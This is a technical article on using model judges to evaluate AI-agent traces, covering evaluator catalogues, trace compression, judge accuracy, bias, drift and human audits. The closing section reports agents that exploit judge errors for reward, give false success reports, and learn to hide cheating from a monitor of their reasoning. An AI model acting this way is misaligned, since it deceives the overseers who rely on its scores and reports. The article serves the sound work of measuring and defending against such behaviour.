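The software can't always read what the judge returns. The model may surround the verdict with other text, or reach its output limit halfway through. *CARGO* (Chhabra, Patel and Medrano, 2026) describes a judging system for a technical-support agent at Dell. The system tolerates surrounding text, but if it still can't read the verdict, it records an error and no score. The researchers set no limit on the judge's output in their tests, because reasoning models return an empty answer when they reach one. The five-level sample from AWS allows 500 tokens, so an operator who copies it should test that limit with the chosen model.

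Rejected judgements can distort an average. In an example from AWS's *Understanding results and output*, the service finds 50 sessions, scores 47 and reports an average goal success of 0.72. With yes-or-no scores, that corresponds to 34 successes. The success rate across all 50 could be from 68% to 74%, depending on the three unscored sessions. The average would be too high if the judge failed mostly on long traces and the agent also did worse on those. AWS therefore reports the number of failed judgements next to the average.

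AgentCore stores the score, its label and the judge's explanation under OpenTelemetry's field names. AWS's *Agent details* describes the AgentCore dashboard, which shows each result with the session, trace or span it belongs to. Storing the judge's model, the rubric version and the exact input as well makes it easier to tell whether the agent or the judge has changed when scores fall.

### What AgentCore and Foundry score

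AgentCore Evaluations left preview on 31 March with 13 built-in evaluators, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026). Foundry has nine evaluators for agents. One of them, the comparison with a reference trajectory, doesn't use a model. The two catalogues overlap in four areas. The AgentCore definitions come from AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator*.

| Area | AgentCore | Foundry |
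|---|---|---|
| Goal success | Whether the conversation meets the user's goals | Whether the agent delivers a usable result that meets all requirements |
| Tool selection | Whether the agent chose an appropriate tool | Whether the agent chose the correct tools and no unnecessary ones |
| Tool parameters | How accurately the agent took the parameters from the user's request | Whether every parameter meets six criteria, including type, format and groundedness |
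| Instructions | How well the agent follows its system instructions | Whether the agent's actions follow its rules, procedures and policies |

The other nine evaluators in AgentCore's original set assess the reply, for example its helpfulness, accuracy, brevity or harmfulness. In Foundry, the judges for task completion and task adherence are still in preview, and Microsoft doesn't recommend preview features for production.

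The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes a goal-success judge that reads the whole session, infers what the user wanted and returns "yes" only if the agent achieved all of it. An agent that finds suitable flights and asks whether to book one gets a "no", because the user wanted a booking. By the same logic, a correct escalation at the refund desk might count as a failure, because the customer wanted a refund. The success rate would then depend partly on how many customers ask for refunds they aren't entitled to. The refund rubric avoids this with its sentence about justified escalations.

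An operator can make a goal judge more precise by writing down what a successful session must contain. For live traffic, this works only with general criteria. AgentCore doesn't allow online judges to use assertions, expected replies or expected tool sequences written for each case. They can use the refund rubric, because its four questions are the same for every run.

The judge in Strands Agents' *Tool Selection Accuracy Evaluator* returns a yes-or-no verdict on each tool call. The verdict depends on whether the call was justified at that point in the conversation, so the judge can reject a call to the right tool at the wrong time, such as a refund before the eligibility check.

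Evaluators with similar names can cover different faults. For example, an agent might refund EUR 120.00 after the eligibility check authorised EUR 108.00. AgentCore defines parameter accuracy by reference to values from the user's request, but the refund amount comes from the check. Foundry has a separate judge for whether the agent used tool results correctly, which fits this fault better.

Two of Foundry's judges, one for the user's intent and one for the overall accuracy of tool calls, give a score from 1 to 5 and convert it to a pass or fail. In Microsoft's example, the threshold is 3 and a score of 4 passes. If the typical score fell from 5 to 4, the pass rate would stay the same, so the score is worth tracking too.

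AgentCore has since added judges for skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. AWS's *Skill evaluators* describes one that identifies the steps in the file, decides whether the agent carried out each one fully, partly or not at all, and then gives an overall rating on five levels. This suits a written procedure like the refund desk's, but a run that skipped only the eligibility check could still be rated "Mostly Followed". If the trace doesn't include the text of the skill, the judge returns no result, and a lack of low ratings is then not evidence that the agent followed the procedure.

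According to AWS's *Evaluators*, the company will keep improving AgentCore's built-in evaluators, which operators can't change. Scores may therefore shift even if the agent behaves as before. For comparisons over many months, a custom judge with a fixed model and rubric is safer.

### Fitting a long trace into one judgement

The refund trace is short enough for any judge to read in full, but many traces are not. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's collection, the median transcript was about 11 MB, or roughly six million tokens, more than any of their models could take in. Cutting off the beginning or end is a poor solution because the fault may be in the missing part.

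Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, present a system from Huawei called LiteTrajEval. It shortens every trace to at most 50,000 characters and then makes a single judge call. Before use, a language model reads typical tool outputs and other step outputs from past traces and writes rules that recognise signs of trouble. For each new trace, the software then works without a model until the final call:

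1. It marks each step as "error", "warning" or "ok" according to the rules.
2. It rewrites bulky tool results in a more compact format and replaces text that has already appeared with a short reference.
3. It divides the available characters among the steps. Each step keeps a minimum, which is highest for errors and lowest for "ok" steps. The software first shortens the longest "ok" outputs, then warnings, and errors last.
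4. Within a shortened output, it keeps the passages most relevant to the task and the step, and avoids passages that repeat each other.
5. The judge reads the result and returns scores, the steps where the run probably went wrong, the type of failure and its likely cause.

In the made-up example below, five outputs have to fit into 45,000 characters. Each output gets at least 1,000 characters for an "ok" step, 4,000 for a warning and 10,000 for an error.

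| Status | Original length | Final length |
|---|---|---|
| ok | 30,000 | 5,500 |
| ok | 10,000 | 5,500 |
| ok | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| warning | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| error | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 74,000 | 45,000 |

The software first cuts the longest output to 10,000 characters, then shortens the two longest together until everything fits. The warning and the error remain complete.

Phan and colleagues tested the system on 73 failed runs in which people had marked where the failure occurred. Of these, 44 came from Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, and 29 from the retail part of τ-bench. They compared the system with AgentRx, which makes several model calls per trace. Both systems used GPT-5-mini.

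| | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs detected, Magentic-One | 43 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Failed runs detected, retail | 25 of 29 | 26 of 29 |
| Failures located within three steps, Magentic-One | 35 of 77 | 64 of 77 |
| Failures located within three steps, retail | 16 of 27 | 23 of 28 |
| Total cost | $2.46 | $0.42 |
| Total time | 4.4 hours | 31 minutes |

In one retail run, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The agent said this was possible, but its tool could cancel only whole orders, and the customer lost the other items too. LiteTrajEval flagged the misleading promise, the cancellation and the agent's failure to acknowledge the mistake. AgentRx flagged a much earlier step, where the agent had broken an unrelated rule against sending a message and calling a tool at the same time.

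The comparison favours judges that name more steps, because each extra step is another chance to land near the right one and the measure doesn't penalise wrong guesses. In this example, LiteTrajEval named three steps and AgentRx only one. The test also contained no successful runs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and a judge that flagged every trace would have detected 100% of the failures.

Shortening the least suspicious steps first is also risky if the rules miss the fault. On their own, the status marks flagged only 25 of the 44 failed Magentic-One runs and 9 of the 29 retail runs. In the other 20 retail runs, every step counted as "ok", so the marks did not protect the outputs that mattered. This probably did little harm in the test because the average retail trace had about 36,000 characters and fitted without cuts. The Magentic-One traces are a better test of the shortening because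 they averaged about 83,000 characters.

Huawei now uses LiteTrajEval on an internal agent that investigates faults in a cloud platform and completes hundreds of runs a day. A few log queries return most of the text, and shortening their output accounts for most of the savings. Small models running on the company's own machines worked well enough as judges. Phan and colleagues found the reported failure steps plausible, but they can't measure accuracy because they have no labels for these runs.

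### Reading a compact state instead of the trace

Pakhomov and Nijkamp compress traces further. As an agent works, their program reads each new event once and updates a running state that includes the agent's goal, its current action, unfinished tool calls, files touched, costs and key facts from tool results. The program can turn this state into a short page of text at any time, so a reader doesn't need the original trace.

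They tested this page with 70 questions about 12 real sessions, such as which files the agent touched, which tool it used most and what the user last asked for. A program calculated the correct answers from the trace. Two models answered the questions from the compact page or from the last 100,000 characters of the raw trace. With the page, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.87 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85. With the raw trace, Sonnet 5 scored 0.48, although it read almost 14 times as many tokens and cost $2.37 instead of $0.42. A complete rerun gave similar results.

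The page helped most with questions about the whole session. Scores for listing the files were between 0.13 and 0.20 with the raw trace and close to 1 with the page. The raw trace also worked well for finding the user's latest request, because the request was usually near the end. A plain log of the whole session, shortened to the same 100,000 characters, also scored lower than the page, by 0.25 with Sonnet 5 and 0.33 with Haiku 4.5.

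However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed the questions together with the page, and each question asks for something the page states by name. A simple program could have answered them all without a model. The models in this test also weren't judging the agent's work. The result shows that models find facts more cheaply and reliably on a short page, but not that the page contains what a judge would need. For example, a page that listed "one refund, one eligibility check" wouldn't help a judge decide whether the refund amount was right.

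An operator with a fixed rubric can reduce this problem by designing the page around that rubric. For the refund desk, the page would need the policy text, the eligibility check's result, any other tool results the reply might rely on, the final action, and the complete reply.

The page should also state what it covers. In another experiment, the agent itself worked from such a page while adding up numbers from 120 files. Five of 30 runs failed because the agent took the correct total on the page and added a number that the total already included. After Pakhomov and Nijkamp added a note saying which numbers the total covered, all five runs succeeded. A judge reading a shortened trace could similarly assume that the agent never took an action that was cut from the trace, so the software should mark every cut.

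### Judging against another customer's answer

Even a judge that can read the whole trace usually has no correct answer to compare it with. Many companies keep a set of questions with approved answers, and the judge can use the answer to the stored question most similar to the live one. But that answer was often written for another customer. If someone asks about case 171056262, the closest reference may read "Case 215474133 is currently Closed." A judge that compares the agent's answer with this reference literally will reject a correct answer because the case number and status are different.

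Chhabra and colleagues built CARGO for this situation. It tells the judge that the reference belongs to a different case and shows only the right procedure and structure. The judge also receives the facts known about the live case, and gives each claim in the answer one of three statuses:

- Supported: the claim follows from the known facts.
- Contradicted: the claim conflicts with a known fact.
- Unverifiable: the known facts neither confirm nor rule out the claim.

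A claim counts as a hallucination (a statement the model made up) only if the known facts contradict it. In Chhabra and colleagues' examples, the only known fact is often the case number from the request, so the judge usually can't verify even a correct status.

Before any of this, CARGO checks whether it has a suitable reference. It converts the questions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the live question is to each stored one. If the best match scores below 0.80, CARGO abstains and leaves the trace for human review. A stricter version also abstains when the two best matches are almost equally similar. Chhabra and colleagues call 0.80 a placeholder and haven't yet published results for this check. Similar questions can still require different procedures. For example, a refund question about a lamp may closely resemble one about a mattress,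 even if the shop doesn't accept mattress returns.

In a test, the judge scored 246 short synthetic answers whose correctness was known in advance. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, penalised each kind of answer.

| Answers | No reference | Literal comparison | Literal comparison with known facts | CARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, for a different case (50) | 44% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
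| Correct, with added details that the known facts can't confirm (96) | 64% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Contradicting a known fact (50) | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted procedure (50) | 66% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The literal judge rejected every answer, so its verdicts didn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Giving it the facts of the live case helped only when the instructions also explained how to use the reference. Chhabra and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to the definitions of the scores. In a smaller test, replacing only those definitions in the literal judge's prompt cut the share of correct answers it rejected to 3%.

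In the second row, 46 of the 96 answers contained invented details. CARGO passed 43 of them because it is designed to treat unverifiable claims as neutral. A judge with access to the agent's tool results can be stricter. The refund desk's rubric counts a promise as a fault if no tool result supports it.

The 20% in the last row is a more serious problem. CARGO caught 10 of 26 answers with a missing step, but none of the 10 with a reversed conclusion and none of the 14 that applied the wrong policy. An answer could pass even if it told a customer that a device was not eligible for repair when it was eligible under the correct procedure. The judge had learned to accept details missing from the known facts, and it accepted wrong procedures in the same way. In most of the cases it missed, it wrote that the answer followed the correct approach.

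Clearer instructions didn't solve this. Chhabra and colleagues told the judge to check case details against the known facts and procedures against the reference, but recall on corrupted procedures stayed at 20%. They also gave two model annotators detailed guidelines, including a worked example of this mistake, and had a third model settle disagreements. Together, the three models caught 3 of 10 corrupted procedures.

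Chhabra and colleagues suggest a separate check that compares the answer with the reference step by step. Another option is to add the judge that works without a reference and use it to score only the procedure. That judge caught 66% of the corrupted procedures, but it also penalised 44% of the correct answers. At the refund desk, the rules on tool calls already cover part of the gap.

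## How accurate model judges of traces are

Mohammadi tested model judges on the same 400 support-desk runs used to test the eight rules. The reply-only judge, which received only the request and the final reply, flagged 84% of the loud faults and 45% of the silent ones, but also 33 of the 100 sound runs. The step judge used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, but received the whole run and instructions to check each step against the written procedure. It flagged 98% of the loud faults, 77% of the silent ones and none of the sound runs.

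A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was given the step judge's instructions. It flagged 99% of the faulty runs, the highest recall of the three, but it also flagged all 100 sound runs. It identified the right step in three quarters of the faulty runs it flagged, so a team that tested it only on faulty runs could easily have mistaken it for a good judge.

### Paired discrimination

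Recall alone can't distinguish a judge that detects faults from one that flags a lot of runs for other reasons. Mohammadi made each faulty run by changing one step of a correct run, which allows a direct comparison:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their original runs flagged

A judge scores 1 if it catches every fault without false alarms, 0 if it flags everything, and 0 on average if it flags at random.

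When the agent issues a refund without an eligibility check, its reply is the same as in the original run, so the reply-only judge receives the same text in both cases. It flagged 74% of these faulty runs and flagged their originals just as often. The table shows both measures for each type of fault.

| Fault | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step judge: recall | Step judge: paired discrimination |
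|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Invented argument | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Ignored result | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Unsupported claim | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |
| All | 61% | 0.16 | 86% | 0.83 |

Only the last two types of fault change the reply, so the reply-only judge can detect only those. Separating loud from silent faults doesn't solve the problem, because the judge's recall of 84% on loud faults corresponds to a paired discrimination of 0.39, and its recall of 45% on silent faults corresponds to 0.05.

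Live traces don't come in pairs, but an operator can create pairs by inserting faults into copies of a few dozen sound traces, then run the judge on both versions of each.

### What the step judge missed

The step judge was weakest at checking the agent's reply. Fifty of the faulty runs ended with one of four invented promises, and the judge caught only nine of them. Eight of those nine contained the same sentence, an apology with a EUR 10 voucher. In one missed run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in any tool result. The judge reviewed all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported 92% confidence.

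A model judge's accuracy depends on its instructions as well as its input. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked only about the reply, the model's paired discrimination on faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 1.00 to 0.69. It still caught every skipped check and every wrong amount, but only 6 of 50 wrong tools. A rubric with a separate question about the reply, like the one for the refund desk, may catch more invented promises, but Mohammadi didn't test this.

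Asking the step judge three times and taking the majority verdict tripled the running time without a measurable gain. The majority missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of these, none of the three answers flagged the run. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also found that repeated votes add little when the errors are correlated.

These results come from two small models, one simulated desk and runs with a single inserted fault. Real mistakes can look different from inserted ones. When a model drove the agent through 60 cases, a rerun of the step judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that had gone wrong, compared with 44 of the 50 inserted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that read as if the case had been resolved.

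### The same test with a stronger model

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar paired test with a much stronger judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent was a personal assistant working with simulated accounts and documents. The test used 637 pairs of faulty and sound runs, covering 13 kinds of fault, including made-up claims and actions that never took effect.

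| What the judge could read | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |
| Reply and whole trace | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Trace and final state of the data, through searches (Sauron) | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |

Using a better model therefore doesn't make a judge accurate if it sees only the reply. The negative score means that the judge flagged sound runs more often than faulty ones, probably because some of the inserted faults add false reports of success, which make the reply look better.

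Sauron, the system Sanayei and colleagues built, has one model search the trace and the stored data instead of putting the whole trace into the prompt. The model proposes claims, such as "the saved report gives Amazon spending as $1,147", and a separate check compares each claim with its source. A verdict counts only if the confirmed claims support it. In a smaller test, removing the claim check cut the cost by 40% and lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.03. Removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15.

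Checking the final data matters when a tool call appears to work but changes nothing. On these faults, the judge with the whole trace in its prompt scored −0.20 on paired discrimination, while Sauron scored 1.00. At the refund desk, a judge could confirm from the trace that the refund tool returned "issued", but only the payment system would show whether the money had left.

Sauron's developers also made the test, so an independent result could be lower. They did compare Sauron's judgments with human labels for 2,586 rubric criteria in 100 other runs. Sauron found 97% of the criteria that people had marked as unmet, with a precision of 94%, and disagreed with people on 65 criteria. In 62 of these, the disagreement was about how to interpret the criterion, not about the evidence. Most often, Sauron failed the agent over the literal wording or a single clause of a criterion that the annotators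 considered met. With a judge this accurate, an operator may gain more from rewriting ambiguous criteria than from buying a better model.

### Precision when faults are rare

The next table applies the precision formula to the recall and false-alarm rates above, for three different base rates.

| Judge | 1% faulty | 5% faulty | 20% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi, reply only | 2% | 9% | 32% |
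| Mohammadi, step judge with a 3.6% false-alarm rate | 19% | 55% | 86% |
| Sanayei and colleagues, reply only | 1% | 4% | 16% |
| Sanayei and colleagues, reply and whole trace | 6% | 25% | 62% |
| Sanayei and colleagues, Sauron | 33% | 72% | 92% |

If 1% of traces were faulty, even Sauron would produce two false alarms for every real fault, and the reply-only judge with GPT-5.6 Sol would be worse than picking traces at random.

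The second row uses the top of the 95% confidence interval for the step judge's false-alarm rate. That figure is so high only because the test had few sound runs (100). If the judge had raised no false alarms on 1,000 sound runs, the top of the interval would be about 0.4%. With the same recall and a base rate of 5%, the judge's precision would then be at least 92%.

### TRAIL and the search for the faulty step

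Judges are much worse at locating an error in a run than at detecting that one occurred. The best-known test of this is *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), which uses 148 human-labeled traces from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks. The traces contain 841 errors in about 20 categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, scored 11%.

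Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, and Sanayei and colleagues have since tested newer models:

| Judge | Reported by | GAIA: right span | GAIA: right span and category | SWE-bench: right span | SWE-bench: right span and category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one call per trace | Madvil and colleagues | 55% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
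| GPT-5.4, one call per trace | Madvil and colleagues | 29% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, one span at a time | Madvil and colleagues | 82% | 62% | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one call per trace | Sanayei and colleagues | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron | Sanayei and colleagues | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

With a single call per trace, newer models have hardly improved on the 2025 result. Splitting the work across several calls helps far more, partly because 23% of the SWE-bench traces didn't fit into GPT-5.4's context. With the extra calls, Sauron cost about $5.70 per trace on this benchmark, twice as much as a single call with the same model.

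The two groups' figures aren't directly comparable. Madvil and colleagues describe the span measure as the share of the judge's reported spans that match a human label, while Sanayei and colleagues describe it as the share of human-labelled spans that the judge found. A cautious judge would do well on the first measure, while a judge that reports many spans would do well on the second.

The human labels are also inconsistent. In one trace, an agent kept calling a tool with malformed arguments, and the annotators put the error on the tool's span in steps 4 and 5 but on the model's span in steps 6 and 7. Two of the categories, "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance", have almost the same definition. Some of the low scores therefore reflect problems with the labels.

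In other tests, judges often failed to locate faults. In *CatchBench* (2026), eleven models had to name the decisive mistake in each of 126 failed runs, and the best, GPT-5.5, agreed with the human label in 45% of them. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 identified the first error in 15% of 1,000 research runs.

Newer model judges still often disagree with a human reader about which step made a run fail. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares several judges with a human reader on 30 failed runs. Claude Opus 5.5 named the same step as the human in 15 runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 6 and GPT-6 Astra in 5. But the human may have been wrong too. The paper also measured how the agent's chance of success changed during each run, and only 2 of the 23 steps the human blamed fell in the stretch that decided the outcome. A reviewer can start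 reading at the step a judge names, but that choice is too unreliable to trigger an automatic repair.

### Findings that never reached the alarm

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Human review found 23 defects in one batch of 100 test conversations, but the automatic quality gate passed all 100.

The paper's data point mostly to faults in the software around the judge, although its title blames the judge. In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. The rubric had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge recorded 113 of the 114 as brand voice problems. The gate ignored all three scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed test.

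Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the 125 notes were right, so the judge's own recall and false-alarm rate are unknown. The case is still a good reason to run a trace with a known serious fault through the whole system, from the judge to the alert, before relying on it.

### Bias towards length, position and the judge's own model

When model judges compare two answers, they often favour the longer one or the one shown in a particular position. Yang and colleagues found that both biases are weaker in stronger judges but still present. Position bias matters less for live traces, because a judge usually scores them one at a time. Length bias could matter more, because some agents explain their work at much greater length than others.

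Judges may also favour their own model's work. A 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, cited by Sanayei and colleagues, found that language models recognise and favour text they have written. It is less clear how far this applies to yes-or-no questions about tool calls. In Mohammadi's agent-driven runs, the same model drove the agent and judged it, but there was no second judge to show whether self-preference contributed to the missed faults.

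An operator can test for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour output from its own model, with labelled traces from agents built on two models, A and B, and a judge built on each. If judge A misses more faults than judge B in agent A's traces but not in agent B's, self-preference is a likely explanation.

### Correcting an observed flag rate

A judge's flag rate is usually a poor estimate of how many traces are faulty. The reply-only judge flags 34.4% of traces when only 5% are faulty. If its recall and false-alarm rate are known, however, simple algebra recovers the base rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two sources of flags, which are faulty traces that the judge catches and sound traces that it flags by mistake:

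flag rate = recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

Collecting the terms with the base rate gives:

flag rate = false-alarm rate + (recall − false-alarm rate) × base rate

and therefore:

base rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the reply-only judge, this is (34.4 − 33) ÷ (61.3 − 33), or about 5%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, with a confidence interval, for results from model judges.

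The interval is essential because the division magnifies every error. With a denominator of 28.3 percentage points, a one-point error in the flag rate moves the estimate by 3.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

The false-alarm rate of 33% comes from only 100 sound runs. If the true rate were 30%, the same flag rate would mean 14% of traces were faulty. If it were 36%, the formula would give a negative number. With all sampling errors included, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from zero to about 36%, even with 20,000 judged traces. A person who read 100 random traces and found five faulty ones would have a narrower interval, from about 2% to 11%.

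A better judge makes the correction more useful. If 5% of traces had faults, the step judge would flag 4.3% of all traces. The corrected estimate is 5% if the judge raises no false alarms, but 0.8% if its false-alarm rate is 3.6%. Both estimates are uncertain mainly because of the false-alarm rate, so when faults are rare, most of the labelled traces used to measure a judge should be sound.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its estimate. Its judge decided whether points from two reviews of a scientific paper were similar, with a recall of 61 out of 70 and a false-alarm rate of 3 out of 94. The analysis redrew the papers and both error rates at random 10,000 times, applied the formula to each draw, and took the middle 95% of the results. It set the estimate to zero whenever the flag rate was below the false-alarm rate of 3.2%.

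A second method starts from people's findings and uses the judge only for an adjustment. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a version called PPI++:

base rate = fault rate in the human-read sample + λ × (flag rate in all traces − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose people read 200 random traces and find 12 faulty ones, or 6%. The judge flagged 5.5% of those 200 traces but only 4.3% of all traces, so the sample probably contained a slightly higher share of faults than the full set. With λ = 1, the estimate is 6 + (4.3 − 5.5) = 4.8%. The method chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's uncertainty. If the judge's flags are unrelated to real faults, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the 6% that people found.

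### When the mix of traces shifts

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in live traffic as in the labelled set. A change in what customers ask for can break this assumption, because the reply-only judge flags about three quarters of sound full-price refunds but no sound escalations over expired windows, non-refundable items or other people's orders. If full-price refunds rise by 10 percentage points as a share of sound traces and these escalations fall by the same amount, the false-alarm rate rises from 33% to 41%. With the old rates, the formula would then give a base rate of 31%, although the true rate is still 5%.

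A change in the mix of faults can hide a problem in the same way. The step judge's recall of 86% is an average over six equally common faults. If all faulty traces contained invented promises, the judge would flag only 18% of them. If 5% of traces were faulty, it would flag 0.9% of all traces, and the formula would give an estimated fault rate of 1.1%.

Measuring the rates separately for each type of task helps with the first problem. The second is harder because finding the mix of faults in live traces requires reading traces that the judge has passed.

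### When the judge itself changes

A provider can update a judge model even when the agent hasn't changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five such updates to judges that graded essays. All five changed how severely the judge graded, and at least four changed how well it agreed with human graders. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 but fell from 4.5 to 4.6, so a newer version isn't necessarily a better judge.

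Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several models score the same research proposals. One of the Mistral updates made the judge nearly useless, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed. The update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made scores stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, and a third of the proposals moved across the pass mark.

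Zhang and Yang suggest scoring a small labelled set with both versions, which takes about 200 calls, and choosing the response by what has changed:

| What the comparison shows | Response |
|---|---|
| Most items get the same score | Don't use the new version |
| Items change places in the ranking | Score the old items again, or keep the old version |
| Scores shift but the ranking stays similar | Adjust the scores or the pass mark |

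A small labelled set is better for identifying the type of change than for measuring how large the change is. On the 48 labelled proposals, the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was only 0.45 standard deviations.

A judge's verdicts can change even when its model stays the same. Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test two months later with the same model weights but a newer version of the software that runs the model. Only 289 of 400 verdicts stayed the same. On the faults that leave the reply unchanged, recall fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while paired discrimination remained zero. The step judge was far more stable, with 392 unchanged verdicts. Operators should therefore retest the judge after any change to the model, the prompt or the software that runs it.

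Providers don't always announce changes to their models, so *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled items into what the judge scores each day. If the judge's scores on those items shift, the judge has changed. If scores fall only on live traffic, the cause is more likely to be the agent or its users.

Li tested this on chatbot answers and summaries, using a hidden switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 labelled items, inserted one after every five live items, the method detected the switch in all 60 simulated streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. Detection typically took about 500 live items. With 50 labelled items, inserted one after every twenty live items, the method detected the switch in only 4 of 60 streams of each type.

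Too few labelled items can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li made the judge much stricter, the check using the smaller labelled set responded so slowly that the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams of chatbot answers.

### Drawing and refreshing a human audit set

All these corrections depend on traces that people have labelled. A simple random sample is the safest start, but if 5% of traces are faulty, a sample of 200 would contain only about ten faulty ones. Sampling flagged and passed traces separately and then weighting the results is more efficient. In the made-up example below, a judge has flagged 860 of 20,000 traces.

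| | Traces | Read by people | Faulty among those read | Estimated faulty in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 860 | 200 | 160 | 688 |
| Passed | 19,140 | 400 | 8 | 383 |
| All | 20,000 | 600 | 168 | 1,071 |

The estimated recall is 688 ÷ 1,071, or 64%. Without the weights it would appear to be 160 ÷ 168, or 95%, because the reviewers read a much larger share of the flagged traces than of the passed ones. The estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on the eight faults found among the passed traces. Allowing for chance in that number alone, the true recall could be from 48% to 78%.

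Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, used two model judges to select runs for human review from 150 that benchmarks had marked as failures. People read all 74 runs on which the judges disagreed and a sample of 30 on which they agreed. Sampling the agreements matters because two models can make the same mistake. The final labels showed that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. The audit included only runs marked as failures, so it could not find runs that a benchmark had wrongly passed. Similarly, an audit of only flagged traces cannot find problems in traces that were not flagged.

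Reviewers should not see the judge's verdict, and at least some traces need two reviewers. When two people independently read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. Most of the difference came from real defects that one of them had missed. With only one reviewer's labels, a judge's recall would look too high whenever the reviewer and the judge missed the same defects.

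An operator needs a fixed set of labeled traces to notice changes in the judge and a regular supply of new traces to notice changes in the agent's work. The fixed set should cover every common type of task and include both sound and faulty traces. It needs new labels when the standard changes, for example when the shop shortens its refund window. The operator should sample new traces at random from recent traffic, including ones the judge has passed. When the fixed set no longer resembles current traffic, the operator can replace part of it, but should first score the old and new sets with the same version of the judge. Otherwise, a change in the set could look like a change in the judge.

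Traces used to write or improve the rubric are no longer a fair test of the judge. They are still useful as examples in the judge's prompt, but they shouldn't count towards its measured accuracy.

### Agents tuned against the score

A judge's score becomes less informative once developers use it to improve the agent. Suppose a team compares two versions of the refund agent by how often the step judge flags their runs. In version A, 5% of runs are faulty, with the same mix of faults as in Mohammadi's test, so the judge flags 4.3% of runs. In version B, 8% of runs are faulty, but every fault is an invented promise of one of the three kinds that the judge caught in only 1 of 42 cases. The judge therefore flags 0.2% of B's runs, and the team would choose B even though more of its runs are faulty.

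Developers increasingly use rubric verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a judge relies on the agent's own reports, training can also reward false reports of success. Sanayei and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and others in which models exploited a judge's mistakes to get higher rewards without doing the task better. They also cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide the evidence of cheating.

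This matters more when the score strongly shapes the agent. Zhang and Yang had a model revise research proposals over six rounds using a judge's feedback, and found no sign that it had learned to tailor them to that particular judge. Their test could rule out moderate and large effects but not small ones. Six rounds of revision also give a model far less opportunity to exploit a judge's weaknesses than thousands of training steps would.

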